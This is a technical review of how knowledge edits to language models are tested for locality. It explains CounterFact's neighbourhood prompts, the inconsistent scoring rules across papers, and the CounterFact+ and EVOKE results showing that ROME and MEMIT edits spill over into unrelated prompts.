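# Why neighbourhood locality tests miss collateral damage from knowledge edits

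## What a knowledge edit is and what it should leave alone

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained language model. The fact may be out of date, or the model may have learned it wrongly, and retraining a large model to correct one fact is far too expensive. A good edit changes the chosen fact and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. This second requirement is called locality, or specificity in many papers. Researchers usually check it with about ten fixed prompts on similar subjects, and several groups have found damage that those prompts miss.

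A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the string and runs the model again. The model has no table of facts to look up or correct. When people say that a model knows where the Louvre is, they mean that it puts a high probability on "Paris" after "The Louvre is in the city of".

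Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$, such as (Louvre, located in, Paris). A researcher prompts the model with the subject and relation and reads off the probability of the object. An edit replaces the object but keeps the subject and relation, so $(s, r, o)$ becomes $(s, r, o^*)$. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, edited a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to move the Louvre (the edited subject) from Paris (the original object) to Rome (the new object).

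Researchers deliberately use false facts because, after teaching a model something true, they could not easily tell whether a right answer came from the edit or from the training data. A model that puts the Louvre in Rome almost certainly does so because of the edit. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact from 21,919 false statements. They chose statements to which models assign low probability, because earlier benchmarks had often asked for changes that the model already treated as fairly likely. The separation is good but imperfect, because even before any edit, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22 percent of cases, and the larger GPT-J did so in 16 percent. The problem is worse with zsRE, an older question-answering set that does not rely on false facts. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports 37 percent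 "success" on it for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before any edit.

### The editors

An editor is a method for making such a change. The basic difficulty is that each fact depends on many weights, and each weight affects many facts, as Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*. They first tried the obvious approach, fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model, in this case on the new facts alone. The model learned the new facts, but its accuracy on the other facts fell to almost zero.

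Their remedy was constrained fine-tuning. The training goes ahead, but under a limit on how far the weights may move from their starting values $\theta_0$:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in D} L(x;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta - \theta_0\|_\infty \le \delta$$

$D$ holds the $m$ training sentences for the new facts, $L$ is the training loss, and the choice of norm means that no single weight may change by more than $\delta$. If $\delta$ is very small, the model does not learn the new facts, and if it is large, the model again forgets other facts. Zhu and colleagues wanted to limit the loss on all the other facts directly, but that would have taken too much computation, so they limited the change in the weights instead. A version that trains only one layer, usually called FT-L, is a baseline in much of the later work.

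*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which replaces the fixed limit with small trained networks. These networks turn the gradient (the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning would make for one example) into a more targeted change. For a weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the gradient has 100 million entries, too many to feed into a network, but for a single token it is the product of two vectors, so 20,000 numbers can describe it. MEND's training rewards edits that hold for reworded prompts and keep the model's output on a randomly drawn unrelated input close to what it was.

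ROME and MEMIT edit the model's weights directly. To find where to edit, Meng and colleagues garbled the subject's name at the model's input, then restored one internal state at a time to see which of them brought back the right answer. The states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME therefore changes one weight matrix in one middle layer so that the subject's name calls up the new object. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts together. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that this is about a hundred times as many as other approaches could handle. AlphaEdit, by Fang and colleagues, is a later variant of MEMIT that adds a safeguard for existing knowledge.

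Memory-based editors do not change the model's weights. SERAC, described in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), keeps a list of edits outside the model. For each new input, a classifier estimates the probability that one of the stored edits applies. If the probability is at least 0.5, a second, smaller model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. IKE is simpler. It puts text containing the new fact, along with some worked examples, before the user's question, which *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes as joining two strings.

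IKE leaves the model's weights unchanged but can still change its answers to unrelated questions. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared the editors on GPT-J with CounterFact edits and found that SERAC left 99 percent of the unrelated test answers unchanged, and IKE only 36 percent. The text IKE adds also comes before unrelated questions and probably affects them.

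Most of these methods date from 2020 to 2022, and researchers still use them for comparison. *KLOD* (August 2026) includes ROME, FT-L and AlphaEdit among its baselines. The models tested are also old. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, used GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They explain that researchers who study knowledge editing tend to avoid the newest models because those may already have been trained on the test sets.

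### Three goals

The standard goals for a knowledge edit have hardly changed since the MEND paper, which used the example of changing the UK prime minister from Theresa May to Boris Johnson. Reliability means that the model gives the new answer, so after an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, it answers "Rome" when asked where the Louvre is. Generality (or generalization) means that it gives the same answer when the question is reworded, for example as "In which city would a visitor find the Louvre?" Locality means that a question about something else, such as which team Messi plays for, gets the same answer as before the edit. *ROSE* (2026) uses the same three goals for models that take images as well as text.

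None of the goals means much alone. An editor that does nothing has perfect locality, and this nearly happens in practice. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested GRACE, an editor that keeps its corrections in an added module, by making 1,000 edits one after another in each of three models. Locality stayed at 100 percent, but the edited models gave the new answers only about 2 percent of the time.

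That 2 percent depends on how one scores an answer, since most answers are several tokens long. Teacher forcing scores an answer token by token while feeding the model the correct earlier tokens, so a mistake on one token cannot affect the next. In free generation, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes, as it would in use.

The same GRACE edits scored 37 to 42 percent under the usual scoring method in editing papers, which includes teacher forcing. For single edits across six editors, Yang and colleagues compare success rates of about 96 percent under the usual method with 38.5 percent in a realistic test. Teacher forcing accounts for only part of that gap, because the realistic test also added instructions to the prompt, let the model decide where to stop, and used another language model as judge. When Yang and colleagues kept the instructions in the prompt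 and changed only how the model generated its answers, ROME's score on Llama 3 fell from 93 to 85 percent.

### What locality asks for

Yao and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let $f_\theta$ be the model before the edit and $f_{\theta_e}$ the model after it. The edit consists of a prompt $x_e$ and a new answer $y_e$. It divides all possible inputs into those it should affect, the in-scope set $I(x_e, y_e)$, and those it should not, the out-of-scope set $O(x_e, y_e)$. Locality is then

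$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in O(x_e, y_e)$$

Locality compares the edited model's outputs with the unedited model's, not with the truth. If the unedited model wrongly gave Messi's club as Chelsea, a perfectly local edit to a fact about the Louvre would leave that error in place.

Papers differ on what it means for an edit to leave an output unchanged. Yao and colleagues count an input as preserved when the model's prediction is the same as before. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) notes that the exact formalisms vary, but it also requires the model to keep predicting its earlier output. The MEND paper (2021) set a stricter standard, under which the whole next-token distribution should change very little, on average, over unrelated inputs. Liu and colleagues also define locality by the distance between the model's behaviour before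 and after the edit, but they don't specify which distance to use. Which definition a paper uses matters in practice. Suppose an edit cuts the probability of "Hawaii" after "Obama was born in" from 70 percent to 40, and "Hawaii" is still the most likely next word. The prediction has not changed, but a program that samples from the distribution will now write something else more often than not.

The border between the two sets is also less clear than the notation suggests. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, then the Louvre is in Italy, and "Which country is the Louvre in?" should get a new answer. In the SERAC paper, Mitchell and colleagues place such logical consequences in scope, but they concede that the right scope may be unknown or ambiguous. The Mona Lisa hangs in the Louvre, so presumably it moves to Rome as well, but it is unclear what should happen to the nearest metro station.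 *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires identical output on queries that depend on unrelated knowledge. That rule is clear as long as one can say what is unrelated. The ambiguity does limited harm to testing, because researchers can keep to prompts that nobody would put in scope, such as a question about Obama's birthplace.

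The size of the out-of-scope set is a more serious problem. The set contains every input that the edit should not affect, of any length and on any topic, including inputs that mention the Louvre but ask about something else. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Every locality score is therefore an average over a sample, and it holds for inputs like those in the sample. CounterFact supplies ten prompts per edit, all about subjects that share the edited fact's relation and original object.

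Editing methods that try to protect existing knowledge face the same limit. Fang and colleagues proved that AlphaEdit's weight changes leave the model's output on preserved knowledge unchanged. To represent everything the model knows, they used about 100,000 triples drawn at random from Wikipedia. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the share of CounterFact locality prompts on which the original object was still more probable than the new one fell from 89 to 68 percent. With MEMIT, it fell to 52 percent. AlphaEdit's drop is consistent with the proof, because the guarantee extends only as far as the sampled triples represent the model's knowledge. Even there it is approximate, because the method treats small eigenvalues as zero.

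## How the neighbourhood test is built and scored

Meng and colleagues designed the neighbourhood test because an older test, which came with zsRE, could not distinguish editing methods that change only the target fact from those that also damage other facts. Each zsRE record pairs the fact to edit with one unrelated question, drawn at random. For example, one record pairs an edit to the year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service with a question about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. The locality score is the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers correctly.

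Meng and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 XL with 10,000 records and seven editors: plain fine-tuning, FT-L, ROME, MEND, an older relative of MEND called KE, and versions of MEND and KE trained on zsRE itself. The unedited model answered 24.2 percent of the unrelated questions correctly, and the edited models answered between 23.2 and 24.9 percent. Plain fine-tuning scored lowest, one point below the unedited model, and KE scored slightly above it. These results would mean that none of the seven editors did any real harm, which is hard to believe of plain fine-tuning because Zhu and colleagues had already seen it ruin a model's other facts.

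Meng and colleagues concluded that random questions were poorly suited to detecting damage, because they expected an edit to damage mainly facts about similar subjects, which a random question rarely hits. They expected this partly because ROME treats the layer it edits as a lookup table, with the model's internal representation of a subject as the key. An edit therefore carries over in part to subjects with similar keys and has almost no effect on those with very different keys. So they built CounterFact to test similar subjects.

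### One record

The first record in CounterFact changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. Meng and colleagues took the original fact from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several hand-written sentence templates for each relation. They drew the false answer, English, from other ParaRel facts with the same relation, so it is also a language. To find neighbours, they searched WikiData, a public database, for other people whose mother tongue is French. They put these names into the templates and sampled ten of the resulting prompts.

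The sample includes "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is", "The native language of Montesquieu is", "Michel Rocard is a native speaker of" and "Maurice Genevoix, speaker of". François Bayrou appears three times in different wordings, so the ten prompts cover only eight people. Five of the eight are politicians and none is an actor. In another record, which moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, two of the ten prompts are about the same bank. Across the whole dataset, 82,650 distinct prompts are used about 219,000 times, so each is used for two or three different edits on average.

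These subjects are "near" the edited one in that they share a database entry with it. Meng and colleagues expected them to be near it inside the model too, but the database search does not check that.

The neighbours have to share the original object, French, rather than the new one, English. The test is meant to detect English spreading from Darrieux to other people, which shows only where English is the wrong answer. If the neighbours were English speakers, the same damage would raise the score. In one passage, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues mistakenly give English as the shared object, but their own example (Montesquieu) and the full record in their appendix both have French.

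### Score and magnitude

For each neighbourhood prompt $x$, the researcher reads two numbers from the edited model: the probability of the original object $o$ and the probability of the new object $o^*$. The Neighbourhood Score is the share of prompts on which the original object has the higher probability. With $N$ for the set of prompts and $P_{\theta_e}$ for the edited model's probabilities,

$$\mathrm{NS} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,P_{\theta_e}(o \mid x) > P_{\theta_e}(o^* \mid x)\,\big]$$

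The Neighbourhood Magnitude is the average margin between the two:

$$\mathrm{NM} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \big(P_{\theta_e}(o \mid x) - P_{\theta_e}(o^* \mid x)\big)$$

Suppose the unedited model completes "The native language of Montesquieu is" with French at 60 percent probability and English at 5. If an edit cuts French to 6 percent and leaves English at 5, the Neighbourhood Score still counts the prompt as a full success. The magnitude does reflect the change, because the margin falls from 55 points to 1, but some researchers, such as Fang and colleagues, report only the score.

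With ten prompts, the score for a single edit can only move in steps of ten points, so researchers average over many edits. Meng and colleagues used 2,000 for GPT-J, with these results (all in percent, except the magnitude, which is in percentage points):

| Editor | New object wins, edited prompt | New object wins, reworded prompt | Neighbourhood Score | Neighbourhood Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
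| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 7.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | −50.7 |
| FT-L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 6.8 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | −6.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 5.2 |

The test detects crude damage. Plain fine-tuning taught GPT-J every new fact, but the model also gave the new object a higher probability than the original one on almost 90 percent of the neighbourhood prompts. In the Darrieux example, it would rate English as more likely than French for almost nine in ten of the French speakers sampled.

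GPT-J preferred the false object on 17 percent of the neighbourhood prompts before any edit, so the baseline for these scores is 83.0, not 100. MEND fell 29 points below it, while ROME and FT-L each fell about 4. The difference between ROME and FT-L is within the margin of error, but ROME's edits nearly always held when the prompt was reworded, while FT-L's held less than half the time. Meng and colleagues combine the three percentages into a harmonic mean, which one low value pulls down sharply. ROME gets 91.5, FT-L 68.7 and plain fine-tuning 25.5.

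The magnitude for the unedited model is surprisingly small, with the right answer leading the wrong one by only 7.3 points on average. GPT-J probably assigned most of its probability to words other than the two answers, and the test doesn't count those words.

On GPT-2 XL, the new test revealed damage that the zsRE questions had missed. Plain fine-tuning, which had lowered the zsRE score by one point, lowered the Neighbourhood Score from 78.1 to 40.4. KE, which had seemed harmless, lowered it to 30.9. Versions of KE and MEND trained on CounterFact scored even worse, at 6.9 and 5.5, although their edits still worked on reworded prompts at least 95 percent of the time. They seem to have learned to give the new object in response to any prompt that roughly resembled the edited one.

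This comparison is confounded because the edits and the scoring changed along with the questions. Yao and colleagues provide a better one because they scored both datasets by the share of predictions that stayed the same after the edit. On GPT-J, nine of their ten editors scored lower on CounterFact than on zsRE. The gap was widest for T-Patcher, which adds a neuron to the model for each correction. It left 96 percent of predictions unchanged on zsRE and 8 percent on CounterFact. The edits still differed between the datasets, but Meng and colleagues were probably right that questions about similar subjects reveal damage that random questions miss.

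### Three scoring rules with one name

"Locality" and "specificity" look like single quantities in results tables, but researchers calculate them in at least three ways:

- **Two-answer comparison.** The prompt passes if the original object is more probable than the new one. This is the Neighbourhood Score.
- **Reference match.** The prompt passes if the model's top answer is the correct answer listed in the dataset. Meng and colleagues scored zsRE this way.
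- **Unchanged prediction.** The prompt passes if the model's top answer is the same as before the edit, right or wrong. Yao and colleagues use this rule.

The rules can disagree about the same prompt. Suppose the unedited model ranks Latin first as Montesquieu's native language, French second and English far behind. If an edit leaves these rankings unchanged, the prompt passes the two-answer comparison and the unchanged-prediction rule but fails the reference match. If the edit moves French into first place, the prompt passes the two-answer comparison and the reference match but fails the unchanged-prediction rule.

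The rules also have different baselines. An unedited model always scores 100 for unchanged predictions, because its predictions are compared with themselves. Under the other two rules, its score depends on its knowledge and the difficulty of the questions. ROME on GPT-J therefore scores 78.9 on CounterFact in the paper by Meng and colleagues and 93.6 in the paper by Yao and colleagues. The second score is higher, but it is 6.4 points below its baseline, while the first is 4.1 points below.

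Fang and colleagues use two rules in one table, the two-answer comparison for CounterFact and the reference match for zsRE. Their description of the zsRE score is misleading. They write of predictions that remain unchanged, and define the target as the model's original output. If that were so, the unedited Llama 3 would have to score 100, and it scores 31.9. The target must be the dataset's answer. (Their printed formula for the neighbourhood score also has the inequality the wrong way round, although the sentence beside it is correct.)

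Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, tested AlphaEdit on the same two datasets and counted unchanged predictions on both. The results look like this beside AlphaEdit's own:

| Source | Model | Edits | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 | none | 89.5 (two-answer) | 31.9 (reference) |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 | 2,000 | 67.9 (two-answer) | 32.6 (reference) |
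| Liu and colleagues (*SCAN*) | Llama 3.1 | 1,000 | 45.9 (unchanged) | 78.1 (unchanged) |

AlphaEdit lost about 22 points on CounterFact's neighbours and nothing on zsRE's unrelated facts, but the second row alone gives the opposite impression because the CounterFact score there is twice as high. In the third row, zsRE has the higher score. The two papers also used different models, numbers of edits and editor settings, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the scoring rule alone.

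Some papers seem to mix scoring rules within a single row. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, list zsRE locality scores for Llama 3 of 100 for IKE and 30.7 for AlphaEdit. Their figures for ROME and MEMIT match those of Fang and colleagues to the second decimal, so at least these are presumably based on matches with the reference answer. An unedited Llama 3 scores only about 32 by that rule. The score of 100 almost certainly comes from a different rule, probably one that counts unchanged predictions. If so, it is little help in judging whether IKE is better than AlphaEdit.

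Papers also use the name "neighbourhood score" for different measures. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) describes it as the percentage of neighbouring facts that stay unchanged, which is closer to the unchanged-prediction rule than to Meng and colleagues' comparison. *CounterMoral* (2026), which covers edits to a model's moral judgements, uses the name for a measure on which a higher number is worse. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the rule, the prompts and the unedited model's score are all the same.

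### Use in 2026

Researchers still rely on these tests. Fu and colleagues present 93 percent "neighbourhood success" as one of their main results. Their method trains a model to reason from edited facts that a search program retrieves. On CounterFact with Llama 3 it scored 93.6, above the 89.5 that Fang and colleagues measured for the unedited model. If the two set-ups are comparable, the method improved some of the model's answers about neighbours. That may be welcome, but it is still a failure of locality, and it raises the Neighbourhood Score.

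Other papers from the same year use the same datasets but vary the scoring rule. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) counts unchanged answers on zsRE and CounterFact. *MuEdit* (November 2026) gives the same top-answer formula for zsRE as AlphaEdit and describes it in nearly the same way. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) keeps the usual specificity scores but warns that they may miss gradual changes in behaviour, and it also compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the edit.

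### What the ten prompts leave out

The neighbourhood test would still be narrow even if everyone agreed on a scoring rule. In the Darrieux record, every prompt is about the native language of someone who speaks French. The score would stay the same if the edit changed what the model writes about cooking or Montesquieu's birthplace, or how well it does arithmetic. CounterFact covers about 34 relations, but the neighbourhood prompts for each edit come from only one of them and all have the same correct answer.

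Even on that one relation, the test compares only French and English. An edit could lead the model to write that Montesquieu's native language was Italian, and the prompt would still pass as long as French remained more probable than English.

The prompts are also fixed in advance. Every editor is tested on the same ones, whether it changes one matrix, retrains a whole layer or adds text to the user's question, even though these methods may well do their damage in different places. The prompts are public, so anyone can tune an editor to do well on them. Meng and colleagues chose which layer of GPT-J to fine-tune partly by looking for a peak in the Neighbourhood Score on 50 CounterFact records. That was a fair way to tune a baseline, but a setting that works well on these prompts may be worse for other text.

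The researcher reads two probabilities at a single position without having the model generate any text, so a model that passes could still make an error a sentence later. CounterFact includes prompts for longer passages, but Meng and colleagues used them to check that the text was fluent and agreed with the new fact. They noticed some side effects only by reading the samples.

None of the ten prompts contains Darrieux's name. ROME works through that name, so the edit may have little chance of causing harm on prompts that omit it. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore reran the test with the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt.

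## Putting the edited subject in front of unrelated prompts

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues got the idea for this test from strange completions by an edited GPT-2. After they used ROME to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, mentioning the Louvre led the model to continue "Obama was born in" with "Rome". This also raised the model's scores for words connected with Rome, such as "Vatican". The researchers called this problem "loud facts". The top score among all possible next tokens also rose sharply, which suggests that the edit did more than replace Paris with Rome.

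The work began at a hackathon. Its examples are hand-picked, so they show that an edit can have this effect, but not how often it does.

### How CounterFact+ works

To measure the effect, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each of CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. For the Darrieux edit, the Montesquieu prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French, and the edited model still passes if it gives French a higher probability than English.

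CounterFact+ is narrower than the Obama example because its second sentence always uses the same relation as the edit, so in the Darrieux record that sentence always calls for a language.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and FT-L (constrained fine-tuning of one layer) on GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They made one edit at a time, even with MEMIT. The table gives the Neighbourhood Score in percent, first on the plain prompts and then with the edited statement in front of them.

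| Editor | GPT-2 medium, plain | GPT-2 medium, with statement | GPT-2 XL, plain | GPT-2 XL, with statement | GPT-J, plain | GPT-J, with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 46 | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| FT-L | 52 | 21 | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 72 | 11 | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | not tested | not tested | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

On the plain prompts, MEMIT scores within a point of the unedited model, and ROME is close behind. With the edited statement in front, both fall far below FT-L, and the ranking reverses on all three models. The worst case is ROME on GPT-2 XL, where the score falls from 76 to 14. The model then gives the new object a higher probability than the correct one for six neighbours out of seven. The 99 percent confidence intervals are about a point wide, so chance can't explain these gaps.

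The reversal doesn't make FT-L the best editor. Meng and colleagues had already found that its edits often fail when someone rewords the question, and a weak edit also has less effect on unrelated prompts.

### The unedited model is swayed too

The main objection to CounterFact+ is that the score also drops for unedited GPT-J, from 83 to 63 (top row of the table). The first sentence of the prompt contains the word "English", and language models tend to repeat recent words in their input. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge the drop and suggest that this recency bias may be the cause. Some of the drop in the edited models must have the same cause.

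The simplest correction is to subtract the unedited model's drop from the edited model's. Let $\mathrm{NS}_e$ and $\mathrm{NS}_e^{+}$ be the edited model's scores without and with the statement in front, and $\mathrm{NS}_0$ and $\mathrm{NS}_0^{+}$ the unedited model's. Then

$$\text{extra drop} = (\mathrm{NS}_e - \mathrm{NS}_e^{+}) - (\mathrm{NS}_0 - \mathrm{NS}_0^{+})$$

For ROME on GPT-J this is (79 − 33) − (83 − 63), or 26 points. The other results, also in points, are:

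| Editor | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| ROME | 32 | 36 | 26 |
| MEMIT | not tested | 19 | 22 |

After the correction, roughly half of the drop for ROME and MEMIT remains, and very little of the drop for FT-L.

The subtraction assumes that, if the edit had no effect of its own, the first sentence would make the edited model fail as many additional prompts as it makes the unedited model fail. This may not hold, because "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is an unlikely sentence to the unedited model but a likely one to the edited model, and a model may be more or less likely to copy from a sentence that fits what it has learned. The score also has a minimum. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, it could fall by only 14 more points, so the subtraction may understate the damage there.

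Comparing proportions instead of differences gives the same ranking. With the statement in front, unedited GPT-J keeps 76 percent of its plain score, FT-L 68 percent, MEMIT 49 percent and ROME 42 percent.

The Neighbourhood Magnitude, the average lead of the original object over the new one, is stronger evidence against the objection. In unedited GPT-J, this lead grew from 7 to 11 points when the edited statement came first, even though the original object led on fewer prompts. The statement probably made it clearer that a language should follow, so the model put more probability on languages in general, and often on the right one. Adding the statement changed a lead of 5 points to a deficit of 12 after a ROME edit, and a lead of 7 to a deficit of 2 after a MEMIT edit. With FT-L, the lead grew from 7 to 9. A general tendency to copy can hardly explain the ROME and MEMIT results, because the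 same statement increased the lead in the unedited model.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compared the whole next-token distributions of the edited and unedited models. Here too, the added sentence raised the divergence much more for ROME and MEMIT than for FT-L.

### Mentioning the subject without stating the new fact

The first sentence names Darrieux, which may trigger the edit, and contains the word "English", which any model may copy. A better control would test these effects separately. The prompt "Danielle Darrieux appeared in many films. The native language of Montesquieu is" would test the first. The unedited model has no particular reason to answer "English" here, so if the edited model does, the edit is responsible. To test the second, the prompt could begin with a true sentence about another English speaker, which would let the model copy "English" without naming the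 edited subject.

CounterFact+ contains neither kind of prompt. The closest published measurement is in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which studies why edited models do badly at multi-step questions. After an edit that made Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended might answer "Steve Jobs" instead of naming a college.

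They say this happens because editors train on very few examples, each of which rewards the model for giving the new object after the edit prompt. The model can get that reward by learning a much cruder rule, such as giving the new object whenever the subject's name appears. They call this editing overfit and built a benchmark, EVOKE, to measure it.

EVOKE's Subject Specificity task tests a different property of the edited subject. For an edit that changes the origins of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia, the prompt is "The profession of Spike Hughes is". The prompt doesn't mention Philadelphia, so the model can't copy it from there. Unedited GPT-J gave the new object an average probability of 0.6 percent on such prompts. The average rose to 54 percent after ROME edits and 33 percent after MEMIT edits, but only 0.9 percent after FT-L edits. The right answer was more probable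 than the new object on 80 percent of prompts before editing, 18 percent after MEMIT and 7 percent after ROME.

This settles part of the dispute over copying, since it shows that naming the subject can make the model produce the new object where it makes no sense. But the prompts are about Hughes himself, so they don't show whether the effect carries over into a following sentence about somebody else. The prompt about Darrieux and films would test that.

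### EVOKE's version of CounterFact+

EVOKE also includes Prefix Distraction, a close copy of CounterFact+. It has ten prompts for each of 1,031 edits, such as "Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from", where the right answer is London. Zhang and colleagues scored it by the same rule as the Neighbourhood Score but called the measure the Editing Overfit Score, which is confusing because a *high* score means little overfitting.

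They also report the average probability of the new object, which is easier to interpret. The table shows both, along with the share of reworded prompts on which the edit held in GPT-J. All figures are percentages.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, new object's probability | GPT-2 XL, score | GPT-J, new object's probability | GPT-J, score | GPT-J, edit holds when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 54.6 | 4.6 | 64.8 | 15.5 |
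| Plain fine-tuning | 23.0 | 23.4 | 77.4 | 4.6 | 97.7 |
| FT-L | 12.9 | 40.1 | 7.1 | 56.3 | 45.4 |
| MEND | 46.6 | 17.9 | 36.3 | 29.4 | 54.2 |
| ROME | 45.0 | 15.2 | 26.1 | 32.6 | 99.3 |
| MEMIT | 32.2 | 20.6 | 18.3 | 39.3 | 95.2 |

After reading the false statement, unedited GPT-2 XL gives the new object a probability of 5 percent, which is the effect of copying alone. The probability is 45 percent after a ROME edit and 32 percent after MEMIT. The unedited model's score of 54.6 overstates the copying problem because it counts a prompt as failed even when both answers are improbable and the new one is only slightly more probable.

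EVOKE's GPT-J scores are within about two points of those from CounterFact+ for every editor that both groups tested. The GPT-2 XL scores also match, except for MEMIT, which scored 32 on CounterFact+ and 21 on EVOKE. Many MEMIT edits failed on this model with the published settings, so Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on how far an edit may move the subject's internal representation. That made the edits more successful and probably also more damaging. If so, MEMIT's lead over ROME on GPT-2 XL in CounterFact+ came partly from failed edits.

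The same caution applies to FT-L. Its edits held on only 45 percent of reworded prompts in GPT-J, while ROME's held on 99 percent. When Zhang and colleagues loosened the limit on how far FT-L may move the weights, more of its edits held, but the overfitting got worse. An editor's score on this test is hard to interpret without its success rate on reworded prompts. Weak edits can still do harm, though, as MEND's held on only 54 percent of reworded prompts and it did more damage than MEMIT on both models.

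One attempted remedy, adding paraphrases of the new fact to MEMIT's training examples, made MEMIT worse on every task except rewording, perhaps because it taught the model to give the new object however the prompt was worded. Adding other facts about the same subject helped on all four overfitting tasks. Editing a large batch of facts together made little difference, since each fact still had only a few examples.

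Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), trains the edit so that the model behaves like an unedited one given the new fact in its prompt. On GPT-J, it raised ROME's Prefix Distraction score from 33 to 50 and MEMIT's from 39 to 49. Both scores are still well below the unedited model's 65, and the edits worked slightly less often on reworded prompts.

### Why FT-L comes first in one study and last in another

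Yao and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-J with 804 CounterFact records and seven editors, including three that leave the model's original weights unchanged (SERAC, IKE and T-Patcher). They put the edited statement in front of the neighbourhood prompt, as in CounterFact+, but counted unchanged predictions instead of comparing two answers.

Under their formula, the edited and unedited models read the same prompt, including the false statement. If the statement makes the unedited model answer "English", "English" is also the expected answer from the edited model, so this version needs no subtraction. The next table compares the results with the same editors' scores on CounterFact's plain neighbourhood prompts (percentage of predictions unchanged).

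| Editor | Plain prompts | Edited statement in front |
|---|---|---|
| IKE | 35.6 | 66.0 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 60.5 |
| ROME | 93.6 | 50.4 |
| SERAC | 98.9 | 39.2 |
| MEND | 93.8 | 33.0 |
| T-Patcher | 8.4 | 17.6 |
| "FT-L" | 1.0 | 9.5 |

ROME changed about half of the predictions and MEMIT about 40 percent, so the damage that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found still appears under a rule that accounts for copying.

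SERAC fell from 99 to 39, which is surprising because it never changes the model's weights. The likely cause is its classifier, which looks for inputs that concern a stored edit. Here the input begins with the stored edit word for word, so the classifier probably sent many of these prompts to SERAC's second model, which in this experiment had only 162 million parameters against GPT-J's 6 billion. The question at the end is about someone else and its answer changed, so this is a failure even if the classifier was arguably right to react to text that mentions the edited fact. An editor can therefore fail this test without having damaged the original model.

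Three editors did better with the false statement in front. IKE already puts the new fact before every prompt, so the extra sentence adds no new information. The unedited model's prompt now contains the fact too, which brings the two models' inputs closer together. IKE's performance rose by 30 points, although Yao and colleagues describe it as relatively stable.

The gains for T-Patcher and FT-L probably come from a flaw in the scoring rule. Both methods change nearly all predictions on plain prompts, presumably because the edited model gives the new object for almost any question. When the false statement leads the unedited model to give the new object too, the two predictions match and the prompt passes. The rule corrects for copying, but it also hides damage on prompts where the unedited model copies.

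FT-L comes last here but first in CounterFact+, mostly because the two papers use the name for different methods. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer and limited how far each weight could move. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned a single layer, but they state in their appendix that they always left out the limit, so their FT-L is closer to what other papers call plain fine-tuning.

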